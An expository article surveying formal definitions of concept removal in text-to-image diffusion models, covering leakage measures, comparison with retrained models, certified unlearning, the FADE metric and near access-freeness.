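# Formal definitions of concept removal for text-to-image generative models

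## What a definition of concept removal has to specify

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It is trained on a very large collection of captioned images and can then produce much of what that collection contained, including nudity, a particular painter's style, or the face of a real person. Concept erasure, which some authors call concept unlearning, is the attempt to remove one such thing from a finished model while leaving its other abilities intact. The usual motives are privacy, copyright and safety. Erasure methods generally edit the finished model or change the procedure that generates pictures from it, because retraining the model without the unwanted images costs too much.

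Many concept removal methods exist, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen of them. Statements of what a method must achieve for a concept to count as "erased" are scarcer. Papers usually report how often a classifier still detects the concept in images generated from a set of test prompts, but that rate can be low for several quite different reasons. Understanding them requires some knowledge of how these models generate images.

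### From prompt to picture

Most work on erasure concerns diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain the idea behind them. Take a training image, add random noise in small steps until only noise remains, and train a neural network to undo the steps. A network that has learned to do this can start from pure noise, with no image behind it, and arrive at a new picture. In a text-to-image model the process runs like this:

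- A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt $y$ into an embedding, the vectors that steer the rest of the process.
- The program draws the initial noise $z$, an array of random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Starting from $z_T = z$, the denoising network predicts the noise in the current array $z_t$, given the embedding and the step number. The sampler, the rule that carries out the steps, subtracts part of that noise and repeats.
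- A decoder turns the last array, $z_0$, into the finished image $x$.

A single denoising step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = a_t\,(z_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon_t) + \sigma_t\,\eta_t ,$$

where $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise, $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are numbers fixed in advance, and $\eta_t$ is a little fresh noise, which some samplers leave out. Early steps settle the overall structure of the picture and later ones fill in detail.

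The prompt gets most of its grip through a device called classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out the caption for a share of the images (typically one in ten), so that the same network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

$$\hat\epsilon_t = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,y) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big] .$$

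Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\omega$ is the guidance weight. At $\omega = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\omega = 1$ the sampler uses the plain prediction for the prompt, and above 1 the images match the prompt more closely but vary less. Safe latent diffusion subtracts a further term from this formula that points towards unsafe content, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes, and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

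For a fixed prompt $y$, the model produces different images as the noise varies, some kinds far more often than others. The result is a probability distribution over images, $p(x\mid y)$, for each prompt. This distribution depends on the sampler and $\omega$ as well as the weights.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $y$, $z$, $x$ | prompt, initial noise, finished image |
| $p_0(x\mid y)$ | image distribution of the original model, before any erasure |
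| $p(x\mid y)$ | image distribution of the erased model |
| $p_r(x\mid y)$ | image distribution of the retrained model: same training procedure, from scratch, on the data without the concept |
| $D(x)$ | ideal concept detector: 1 if the image shows the concept, 0 if not |
| $\hat D(x)$ | the imperfect classifier that stands in for $D$ in experiments |

With these symbols, leakage is the probability that the erased model produces the concept when prompts come from some stated distribution $Q$:

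$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}\big(D(x)=1\big)\Big].$$

An experiment can only estimate $L$ from a finite number of images. A model that still draws the concept in 1% of its images has a 37% chance of never drawing it in a test of 100 images.

### Asking for the missing dog

After "dog" is erased from a model, a prompt for a dog often produces a coherent picture of something else. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is little evidence of removal, since diffusion models also produce coherent pictures for gibberish such as "asdf hjasfk". The erased model may no longer be able to generate a dog, or it could equally still have that ability but produce something else in response to the word.

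Lu and colleagues develop these possibilities into two accounts of erasure. On the avoidance account, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides denoising, so the model steers away from a concept it can still represent. On the destruction account, the prompt still guides denoising towards a dog, but dog images have become so improbable under the model that the process ends at something similar instead. If a method works by avoidance, other inputs, such as an unusual embedding or a half-finished picture, should still be able to produce the dog. Destruction should prevent this, but with a greater risk of damaging similar concepts. Real methods fit this distinction only roughly when researchers test them.

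Many methods look like avoidance by construction. *SELECT* (2025) abstracts them as redirection towards an "anchor" concept: find the change $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ that minimises

$$d\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_{W+\Delta}(R),\, f_W(R)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's behaviour, $c$ the concept to erase, $a$ the anchor, $R$ the other concepts, $d$ a measure of difference and $\lambda$ the weight on preservation. The usual anchor, according to Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, is a neutral concept or an empty prompt. If $c$ stands for prompts with the word "dog" in them, a model can make the first term zero by treating those prompts as requests for its anchor, with its ability to draw dogs intact.

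Avoidance and destruction can produce exactly the same $p(x\mid y)$ for the prompt "an image of a dog", so no number of samples at that prompt will tell them apart. Telling them apart would require other inputs or closer access to the model.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws a separate distinction, from law and policy, between removal and suppression. Removal means eliminating the effect of particular training data on a model's parameters. In its simplest form, it requires training a new model without that data, and it applies to discrete items such as individual photographs or drawings. Suppression means making certain content less likely in the outputs by editing the trained model or putting a filter around it.

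Suppressing a model's outputs may leave intact everything it learned from the images. Excluding the images from training may not prevent the model from producing the content either, because generative models generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a figure that resembles him.

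The distinction between destruction and avoidance does not match the one between removal and suppression. A method that drives down the likelihood of dog images until the model cannot draw a dog destroys the concept, but under Bogen and colleagues' classification it is suppression, because the dog photographs helped shape the weights and nobody retrained the model. CommonCanvas is the opposite case, where the training data for a concept is absent but the model can generate it anyway. A claim that a concept is "gone" may refer to the training data, ordinary outputs or what the model could be made to do, and each of these needs its own evidence.

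### Six things to fix

A definition that a given model can either meet or fail must state six things. One is what specifies the concept, which is hard enough to be discussed separately below. Another is what to compare the erased model with, which can be the original model, the retrained model or an explicit target distribution. A definition that only limits a rate needs no comparison.

A definition also has to specify whether it covers only prompts that name the concept, every possible prompt, or every embedding, including embeddings that no sentence would produce. It has to specify the user's access to the model too. A visitor to a website can do little besides type prompts, while the owner of a downloaded copy can feed in embeddings, pick the initial noise or train the model further. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) distinguishes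 attackers who write prompts without access to the erased model from attackers who use its gradients to optimise prompts.

A definition has to state whether its tolerance for leakage is an average over prompts or a limit on each prompt. A model that always produces the concept on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest has an average leakage of 1%, but it violates a limit of 1% on each prompt. Finally, the definition has to say what the model must still be able to generate. Without this preservation clause, a model that outputs a grey square for every prompt would satisfy the definition.

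Published definitions specify these parts very differently. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bases its definition on the words that name a concept. Wang and colleagues use an ideal detector and all prompts, and Mansi and colleagues use a region around the concept's embedding.

| | *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Wang and colleagues | Mansi and colleagues |
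|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | words that name it | ideal detector on images | embedding of a reference prompt, plus ideal detector |
| Comparison | original model's outputs, for preservation | original model's internal activations, for preservation | none |
| Inputs | any prompt containing those words | all prompts | embeddings within distance $r$ of the reference, along chosen directions |
| Access | prompts | prompts | embeddings |
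| Tolerance | no identifiable trace | probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each prompt | upper bound on the average probability |
| Preservation | neighbour concepts stay close, unrelated prompts indistinguishable | average change in activations below $\gamma$ | none |

These definitions can judge the same output differently. Wang and colleagues found that a model with "horse" erased may still draw a horse for the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack". Under their definition, the erasure has failed unless the horse appears with probability below $\varepsilon$. Under the word-based definition, this is not a failure, because the prompt does not contain the word "horse". If the prompt counts as unrelated to "horse", that definition's fidelity clause even favours keeping the original behaviour, including the horse. Under the definition from Mansi and colleagues, the verdict depends on how far the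 racetrack prompt lies from the reference prompt and how much probability the definition assigns to embeddings like it.

### Prompts, pictures or a detector

Naming the concept in words is the simplest way to specify it and the most common starting point for an erasure method, but words can cover too little. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) shows an example in which a model still produces Van Gogh's style after the erasure of "Van Gogh style", when given the prompt "A painting of starry night". Words can also cover too much, or the wrong thing. *Follow the Flow* (2025) discusses "bat", "bow" and "crane", which image models often render in their most common sense regardless of what the user meant. The word "crane" alone doesn't specify whether to erase the bird or the machine, so a method that starts from it will probably act on whichever sense the model generates most often.

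Defining a concept by a set of pictures avoids the ambiguity. A set of bird photographs would exclude the machine, and a folder of Van Gogh's paintings would include *The Starry Night* regardless of the prompts. Pictures are also the natural choice for anyone who cares about removal, because $p_r$ is undefined until someone decides which images to leave out of the training data. They also work in output-based definitions. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) represents each unwanted concept by a distribution of images and includes a formulation that needs only samples from it.

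A definition has to specify what belongs to the concept, which is hard to decide. Bogen and colleagues ask what one would delete to get rid of Spiderman. Copyrighted drawings clearly qualify, but images of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween might not. Extending the deletion to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form would remove a great deal that nobody objected to. Requests from private individuals raise the same difficulty, because a person who wants to be forgotten may appear in the background of someone else's photograph. Styles are even harder to delimit. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, and whether the answer should be the same in the other direction.

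A detector on the outputs works the same way regardless of the wording of the prompt or the history of the data. If an image shows a horse, it counts whether the prompt named the horse or only mentioned a jockey. The detector can also give a graded score instead of a yes or no. *TILDE* (2026) scores the evidence for a concept in an image and limits the expected score after erasure. A detector is the right kind of specification for claims about what a model will or won't show, because it is the only one of the three that refers directly to the generated images.

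It does, however, leave the hard question of whether an image shows the concept to the detector $D$. A proof can assume an ideal detector, but an experiment needs a specific classifier and threshold, and these choices vary widely. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an image as nude if NudeNet, a standard nudity detector, gives any exposed body part a score above 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.7 and accepts only four labels. An image with an exposed breast at a score of 0.6 is therefore a leak in the first paper and a success in the second. The first paper also uses different criteria for different concepts. An artist's style counts as present if its label is among the classifier's top ten guesses, while a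 church has to be the top guess.

Errors in the classifier also distort the measured rate. If $\hat D$ misses a share $m$ of the images that show the concept and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that do not, the expected result is

$$(1-m)\,L + f\,(1-L).$$

If the detector has a false-alarm rate of $f = 3\%$, a perfectly erased model scores 3%. If it has a miss rate of $m = 50\%$ and no false alarms, a leakage of 10% is measured as 5%. Detection is harder for copyright. Bogen and colleagues argue that no programmable measure of similarity matches what courts mean by "substantially similar", so a definition of erasure for infringing images would need a detector that nobody knows how to build.

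### Erasing "vehicle" and getting a bicycle

These choices are hardest to make for broad categories. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a tree with eleven broad classes, 79 everyday objects beneath them, and variants by size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". They define the set to erase as the target and everything below it in the tree, so erasing "vehicle" should also erase cars, buses and red cars. They then applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts and used automatic classifiers to check what appeared.

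Removing a concept barely affected its subclasses. When "vehicle" was the target, prompts for specific vehicles and their variants still produced images that the classifier labelled as vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the eleven classes, the figure stayed above 80% for all six methods (the study's text gives eight, but its results table supports seven). Removal worked somewhat better for kitchen and indoor objects, where the figure fell from 95% and 86% respectively to between 57% and 66%.

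Saha and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods, and by their definition it is one. But the methods were given the word "vehicle" and tested on the whole category. The word doesn't specify which subcategories to remove, and a method that redirects prompts containing it has met its objective. A user who wanted no vehicles has good reason to complain if a bicycle still appears on request after "vehicle" is erased. Still, most of the blame seems to belong to the specification, because the user had in mind a property of images but specified it only with text.

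That defence does not cover all of the study's results. After erasing "bird", several methods suppressed "a bird" but still drew "a red bird", a prompt that contains the erased word. Across targets and variants like these, the concept still appeared in roughly 23% to 35% of images, down from about 92%. Those are failures under any of the three specifications. The results for "couch" are stronger evidence. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" (red couch, large couch and so on) in a single operation, the models kept drawing couches. Erasing them one after another worked considerably better. The list was the same both times, so the wording of the concept cannot explain the difference.

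## Matching a model that was trained without the concept

After "couch" is erased, a model must still draw something when prompted for a couch, and the word "erasure" doesn't specify what. Under this definition, the correct output is whatever the model would draw if it had been retrained without any couches in its training data. An erasure method succeeds if nobody can distinguish the model it produces from the retrained one. *TILDE* describes the retrained model as the gold standard, although its own method targets a reweighted version of the original model's distribution.

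The idea comes from privacy research. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with a notice that the UK Biobank sent to researchers after some participants withdrew from its medical database of half a million people. Thousands of models had already been trained on the database, and deleting a participant's record does not change those models.

### From equal weights to equal pictures

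Let $S$ be the training data, $F$ the part of it to remove, and $A$ the training procedure. Training involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the images differ from run to run, so $A(S)$ is a distribution over models. An unlearning procedure $U$ takes a finished model and edits it. Exact unlearning, in the form that Ginart and colleagues gave it for a single data point, requires

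$$U(A(S),S,F)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(S\setminus F),$$

where the sign means "has the same distribution as". Every possible set of weights must be exactly as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax the equality. In their approximate version, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[U(A(S),S,F)\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S\setminus F)\in W]+\delta,$$

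and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small exception. Suppose that 2% of retraining runs produce a model with some odd habit, such as putting swirls in every sky. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, unlearning must produce that habit in between 1.8% and 2.2% of runs.

A definition cannot simply require the unlearned weights to lie near the retrained ones, because nearby weights can still reveal the removed data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which the $i$-th weight is nonzero only if the $i$-th example was in the training data. Shrinking this weight from 3 to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight can tell that the example was there. Their own method therefore adds random noise to the training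 objective to hide such traces.

The third version concerns only what the model produces. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, call a removal exact if, for every input, the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution. For an image generator this becomes

$$p(x\mid y)=p_r(x\mid y)\quad\text{for every prompt } y .$$

Equal distributions over weights imply equal distributions over pictures, but the reverse does not hold. A developer could take the retrained model and hide the deleted photographs in weights that never affect the output. The distribution over pictures would stay the same even though the weights contained the photographs.

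Matching one prompt at a time can also miss differences that appear only across several pictures. Suppose half of all retraining runs produce a model that renders unknown styles in blue, and the other half produce one that renders them in red. An unlearned model that uses blue or red at random for each picture, with equal probability, has the right distribution for any single picture. But a user who requests ten pictures will almost certainly see both colors, which no retrained model would produce.

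All three versions include preservation automatically. The retrained model can still draw everything that the remaining data taught it, so an erased model that outputs only grey squares would not match it. Some damage to other concepts is acceptable, because if removing couches from the training data makes a retrained model worse at armchairs, the erased model should be worse at them too.

### What retraining costs and what it leaves out

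Discarding the old model and retraining with $A(S\setminus F)$ trivially satisfies each version. Guo and colleagues note that this achieves $\varepsilon=0$, and Ginart and colleagues conclude that the whole difficulty of deletion is computational. That difficulty is large for text-to-image models. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 hours of computation on A100 chips. Retraining it without one painter's work would take almost as long, because nearly all of its 600 million training images would remain.

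For simpler models, there are exact or certified methods that need less computation. Guo and colleagues correct a linear classifier with a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the training objective to estimate the weights that training would have produced without the deleted example. For a model with $d$ weights, the step needs a $d\times d$ matrix, so a billion weights would mean $10^{18}$ entries. The proof also assumes that the training objective is convex, which is not true for diffusion models.

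Ren and colleagues are among the few to have trained a text-to-image model without a broad concept, in their case art. Their work shows how many decisions are involved in training a model "without the concept". They started with a collection of photographs and removed images in two stages. They first searched the captions for art-related words, then used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They set the thresholds by inspecting images by hand. The caption filter removed 4.7% of the images and the image filter 16.7%, which left 9.11 million.

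Some art remained afterwards. In a hand-checked sample of 10,000 images, the number containing art had fallen from 315 to 71, and what remained was mostly sculptures, logos and installation art. At that rate, the full training set still held about 65,000 such images. Whether they matter depends on the concept being removed. For example, a photograph of a statue is harmless if the concept is painting but a failure if it is sculpture.

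A model retrained on filtered images still has some indirect exposure to the removed concept if it keeps Stable Diffusion's usual text encoder. That encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and may have learned what paintings look like. Ren and colleagues replaced it with BERT, an encoder trained only on text, and trained the other components from scratch. BERT's training text presumably mentioned Van Gogh, so even this model had exposure to descriptions of art.

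The new model took 11,432 A100 hours to train, far fewer than Stable Diffusion, mainly because its training set was much smaller. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it would take to retrain an existing large model.

### Why certificates tend to destroy accuracy

Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining from scratch. The leading certified method for neural networks is noisy fine-tuning. The developer shrinks the trained weights if they exceed a fixed size, then trains for $T$ more steps on the remaining data, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to it. With enough noise, an observer can't tell whether the fine-tuning started from the original model or from a retrained one.

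In practice, the noise can ruin the model. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

They also give an argument that part of the trouble lies in the guarantee. The usual certificate covers every possible starting point, and it fixes $T$ without looking at the starting weights. It must therefore hold for random, untrained weights as well. Call a final model bad if its accuracy falls below some threshold. The certificate then implies

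$$\Pr[\text{bad}\mid\text{random start}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{bad}\mid\text{trained start}]+2\delta .$$

If $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$, and unlearning a trained model gives a bad result only 5% of the time, then running the same procedure from random weights must give a bad result at most 13.6% of the time. But running $T$ steps from random weights amounts to training a model from scratch, so $T$ cannot be much smaller than the number of steps that the fastest possible retraining needs. A certificate of this kind therefore cannot guarantee both good accuracy and far fewer steps than retraining.

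The argument covers only methods whose number of steps does not depend on the starting weights, and it assumes that training to a slightly lower standard takes about as long as training to the full one. Dolgova and Stich propose a way around the argument. Unlearning only has to hide the difference between two particular starting points, the model trained on everything and the model trained without $F$. These are usually much closer together than two arbitrary models, so less noise is enough. They also add the noise to one block of weights at a time, and with both changes their classifiers lose much less accuracy.

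The new certificate depends on a bound on the distance between the original and retrained weights. For a large text-to-image model, the obvious way to measure that distance is to retrain the model without the concept, which is what concept removal is meant to avoid. Dolgova and Stich use practical estimates, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates. Their experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, far below the scale of Stable Diffusion.

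Another weakness of these certificates is that they compare the unlearned model with the result of applying the same noisy procedure to a retrained model, rather than with the retrained model itself. A procedure that overwrites all the weights with random numbers passes with $\varepsilon=0$, since its result does not depend on the model it starts from. Unlike exact unlearning, these certificates therefore do not ensure that the model keeps its other abilities. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that the guarantee does not certify high utility.

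### FADE: comparing models by their likelihoods

If a retrained model is available, a researcher can measure how far an erased model's pictures are from it. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a measure called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE. For a prompt $y$ it is

$$\text{FADE}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r(\cdot\mid y)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p_r(x\mid y)}\right].$$

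The first term is large when the retrained model often generates images that are improbable under the erased model, and the second is large when the erased model often generates images that are improbable under the retrained one. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and their sum is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose every picture is either "blue and wavy" or "plain". The retrained model draws blue and wavy pictures 90% of the time, and the erased model draws them 10% of the time. Each term is then $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9\approx 1.76$, and FADE is about 3.5. A detector for Van Gogh's style might still give both models a perfect score, since neither draws a Van Gogh.

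Diffusion models do not provide $p(x\mid y)$ directly, so Cho and colleagues estimate the ratio from the denoising error:

1. Draw a picture $x$ from one of the models, encode it as $z_0$, and add random noise $n$ to get a noisy version $\tilde z_t$ for each step $t$.
2. Ask each model to predict the noise. Diffusion training minimises an upper bound on $-\log p(x\mid y)$, and the part of the bound that matters here is the sum over steps of $\gamma_t\lVert n-\hat\epsilon(\tilde z_t,y)\rVert^2$, where the weights $\gamma_t$ follow from the noise schedule.
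3. Subtract one model's bound from the other's. Terms that depend only on the schedule cancel.

The result is

$$\log\frac{p_r(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)}\approx\mathbb{E}_{n}\sum_{t>1}\gamma_t\Big(\lVert n-\hat\epsilon(\tilde z_t,y)\rVert^2-\lVert n-\hat\epsilon_r(\tilde z_t,y)\rVert^2\Big),$$

with $\hat\epsilon$ for the erased model and $\hat\epsilon_r$ for the retrained one. If the retrained model predicts the noise better, the picture is more likely under that model.

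The approximation assumes that the gap between the bound and the true likelihood is similar for both models, and that the error in the last denoising step is too. Cho and colleagues justify these assumptions by noting that the models have the same architecture and largely the same training data. This is convincing for two retrained models, but an erasure method may distort the denoising network in ways that ordinary training never would, so the assumptions are weakest where FADE is largest. The formula also omits the guidance weight, although the images a user sees depend on it.

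### The UnlearnCanvas test

Cho and colleagues applied FADE to UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of single objects in 50 synthetic artistic styles, with prompts such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". They used four methods to erase the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh styles, one at a time. They then used a separate classifier to measure how often the pictures no longer showed the target style.

| Model compared with a retrained model | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh | Pictures not classified as the target style |
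|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 | 99–100% |
| Original model | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 | 0% |
| Erased with ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 | 100% |
| Erased with EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 | 98–100% |
| Erased with SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 | 26–89% |
| Erased with SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 | 77–97% |

Every method moved the model further from the one retrained without the concept than it had been before erasure. EDiff scored almost perfectly on the classifier, but it was roughly three to four times as far from the retrained model as the original model was, even though the original still generated the target style every time.

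The pictures explain much of this. When prompted for a style they had not been trained on, the retrained models consistently produced a particular wrong style: red and blue watercolour for Monet, brown and blue with wavy backgrounds for Picasso, and a cooler blue for Van Gogh. Models trained with different random seeds produced the same wrong styles. ESD and EDiff instead produced pictures with hardly any style, because they train the model to treat the style prompt as if it were empty or a request for a neutral image.

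Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in language models in a companion experiment. They asked the models for the profession of an invented author's father, which was missing from the training data. Retrained models favoured similar plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer, while unlearned models refused to answer, repeated a single word or wrote gibberish.

Neutral pictures can reveal the erasure. If a model produces convincing pictures in every style except Van Gogh's, an observer can guess what its developer removed. Deng, Li and colleagues found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) that someone with both the original and edited weights can work out which concepts a developer erased.

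FADE cannot establish whether an erasure method removes knowledge or only hides it, although Cho and colleagues interpret the large distances as a sign of hiding. A model that had lost the ability to paint like Van Gogh and responded with neutral pictures would also be far from the retrained model. FADE also does not track whether the concept still appears. After SalUn, 74% of the pictures for Van Gogh prompts still counted as Van Gogh, and after ESD none did, yet the two methods had similar FADE scores. The test does show that these methods fail to imitate a model that never saw the style. Someone who only wants the style to stop appearing would reasonably choose ESD over the original model, whatever the distance.

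The reference models also have two weak points. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned their original models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they do not state which weights they used to start the retrained models. Those weights probably also came from Stable Diffusion, because a benchmark like this offers narrow data for training a text-to-image model from scratch. The retraining data excluded the benchmark's own imitations of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, but a model that started from Stable Diffusion had probably already been trained on plenty of the artists' work. Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the training images for the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork. A shared starting point would also help explain why two of the retrained models differ by less than 2. Two models trained from scratch might differ much more.

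The other problem is that the retrained models lacked all three styles, while each erased model had lost only one. A proper reference for erasing Van Gogh could still imitate Monet, and might produce something like a Monet when someone asks for a Van Gogh. The actual reference could not, so some part of each distance comes from the other two missing styles. Comparing a model that lacks one style with a model that lacks all three would show how much.

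Neither problem seems likely to reverse the ranking, because the original and erased models were compared with the same reference and the gaps between them are wide. But the test measures agreement with a model that was fine-tuned with part of the dataset left out. Nobody has yet run it against a large model trained from scratch without a painter's work.

### Near access-freeness

A two-way comparison penalises an erased model even when it produces the concept less often than the retrained model does. If the retrained model still produces the concept in 20% of its pictures and the erased model never does, the first term of FADE is infinite. A one-way comparison removes this penalty.

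Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed one for copyright. A claim of infringement in the United States needs proof that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Accidental similarity is lawful. They therefore compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work $C$, for instance one trained on everything except $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work $C$, every prompt $y$ and every output $x$ that it can produce,

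$$\log_2\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\text{safe}_C(x\mid y)}\le k .$$

No picture can be more than $2^k$ times as likely as it is under the safe model. Adding up the probabilities of all pictures that resemble $C$ gives the main guarantee:

$$p(\text{similar to } C\mid y)\le 2^k\,\text{safe}_C(\text{similar to } C\mid y).$$

With $k=3$ bits, a 0.1% chance under the safe model becomes at most 0.8%. With $k=10$ the bound is 102%, which guarantees nothing.

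The definition allows the model to draw any picture less often than the safe model does. Suppose the safe model draws the concept 20% of the time, and an erased model behaves like it except that it never draws the concept. The remaining pictures become 1.25 times as likely, so $k$ is only 0.32. If the erased model instead always draws neutral pictures, which the safe model draws 1% of the time, $k$ is at least 6.6.

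Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and give every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. A picture that only one model has memorised is improbable under the other, so the combined model rarely produces it. For each prompt,

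$$k_y\le-\log_2(1-d),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two models, which is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have no outputs in common. If $d=0.5$ and one of the models draws a certain painting once in a million pictures, the combined model draws it at most twice in a million.

### Copying in spite of the bound

The guarantee covers one picture from one prompt, and Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this is not enough to prevent verbatim copying. One proof uses a training procedure that secretly stores each work under a short description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user enters the description, the model trained on the half of the data containing the work returns it with certainty, while the other model, which never saw the work, gives it a minute probability. The work is the only output that both models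 can produce, so the combined model produces it every time. The formula for $k_y$ still holds, but the two models barely overlap at that prompt, so $k_y$ is too large for the bound to limit the probability of copying.

Fixing a small $k$ for all prompts does not rule out leaks of training data. Cohen's other result concerns models that satisfy the definition for any chosen $k$ above zero, with random coin flips as the safe model, yet let a user reconstruct the whole training set with more than 99% probability by asking enough questions. For example, $k=0.1$ allows the model to answer "1" up to 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. This bias can encode one bit of a stored image, which a user can recover reliably by repeating the prompt about two thousand times.

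Cohen designed these training procedures to defeat the definition, and says near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But a definition should exclude such procedures, and users of an image generator do make many requests. Cohen's alternative compares everything a user produces in a session with what the same user would have produced from a model trained without the work or anything derived from it.

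Applying near access-freeness to concepts instead of single works makes the retrained model the safe model, and the guarantee then limits leakage at each prompt to $2^k$ times the retrained model's leakage. The safe model's probability of producing a particular painting should be vanishingly small, because it could do so only by an extraordinary coincidence. Its probability of producing a concept may not be small, as CommonCanvas's pictures of Mickey Mouse show. If a retrained model draws the concept in 20% of its pictures for some prompt, $k=3$ gives a bound of 160%, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 100%.

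The construction also loses its advantage, because the many images in Van Gogh's style would all have to go into the same half of the data. The model trained on the other half would already be a retrained model, and a developer could just use it. Cohen's alternative has a similar limit. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, a form of training in which any one item has little effect on the resulting model, and the proof requires that at most one item in the data derives from each protected work. A collection with a hundred Van Gogh paintings does not meet the equivalent condition for his style.

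Near access-freeness also differs from concept erasure in purpose. Copyright protects particular expressions but not ideas, and Vyas and colleagues deliberately allow a model to use ideas from the works it has seen. A style or a kind of content is closer to an idea than to an expression, so near access-freeness was designed to permit much of what concept erasure is meant to remove.

### Identical weights from different data

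All of these definitions treat closeness to the retrained model as evidence that the concept's images no longer have any influence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that such closeness does not prove this, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Each training step uses the average gradient, or direction of improvement, over a small batch of examples. Many different batches have nearly the same average. A developer can therefore take the record of a training run and try to replace every batch that contains an unwanted example with one that lacks it but would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The altered record describes a run that never used the example but ends at the same model, up to a small error. Thudi and colleagues forged such records for standard models and datasets.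 A developer who receives a deletion request could leave the model unchanged and present the forged record as proof of compliance.

The objection defeats definitions that require only that two sets of weights be close. It is weaker against Ginart's and Guo's definitions, which compare how often unlearning and retraining produce each model. Returning the old model unchanged satisfies exact unlearning only if retraining would produce such models equally often, and a single forged run does not show that. This is compatible with Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms.

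However, this reply makes the definition very hard to check. The public sees one erased model, which is a single draw from a distribution, and estimating the distribution of models trained without the concept would require retraining many times. A low FADE score would show that two finished models produce similar images, but not how either model was produced. That is enough for a user who cares about the pictures, but an artist who wants their work out of the training process needs evidence about that process. Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a developer ran a stated algorithm.

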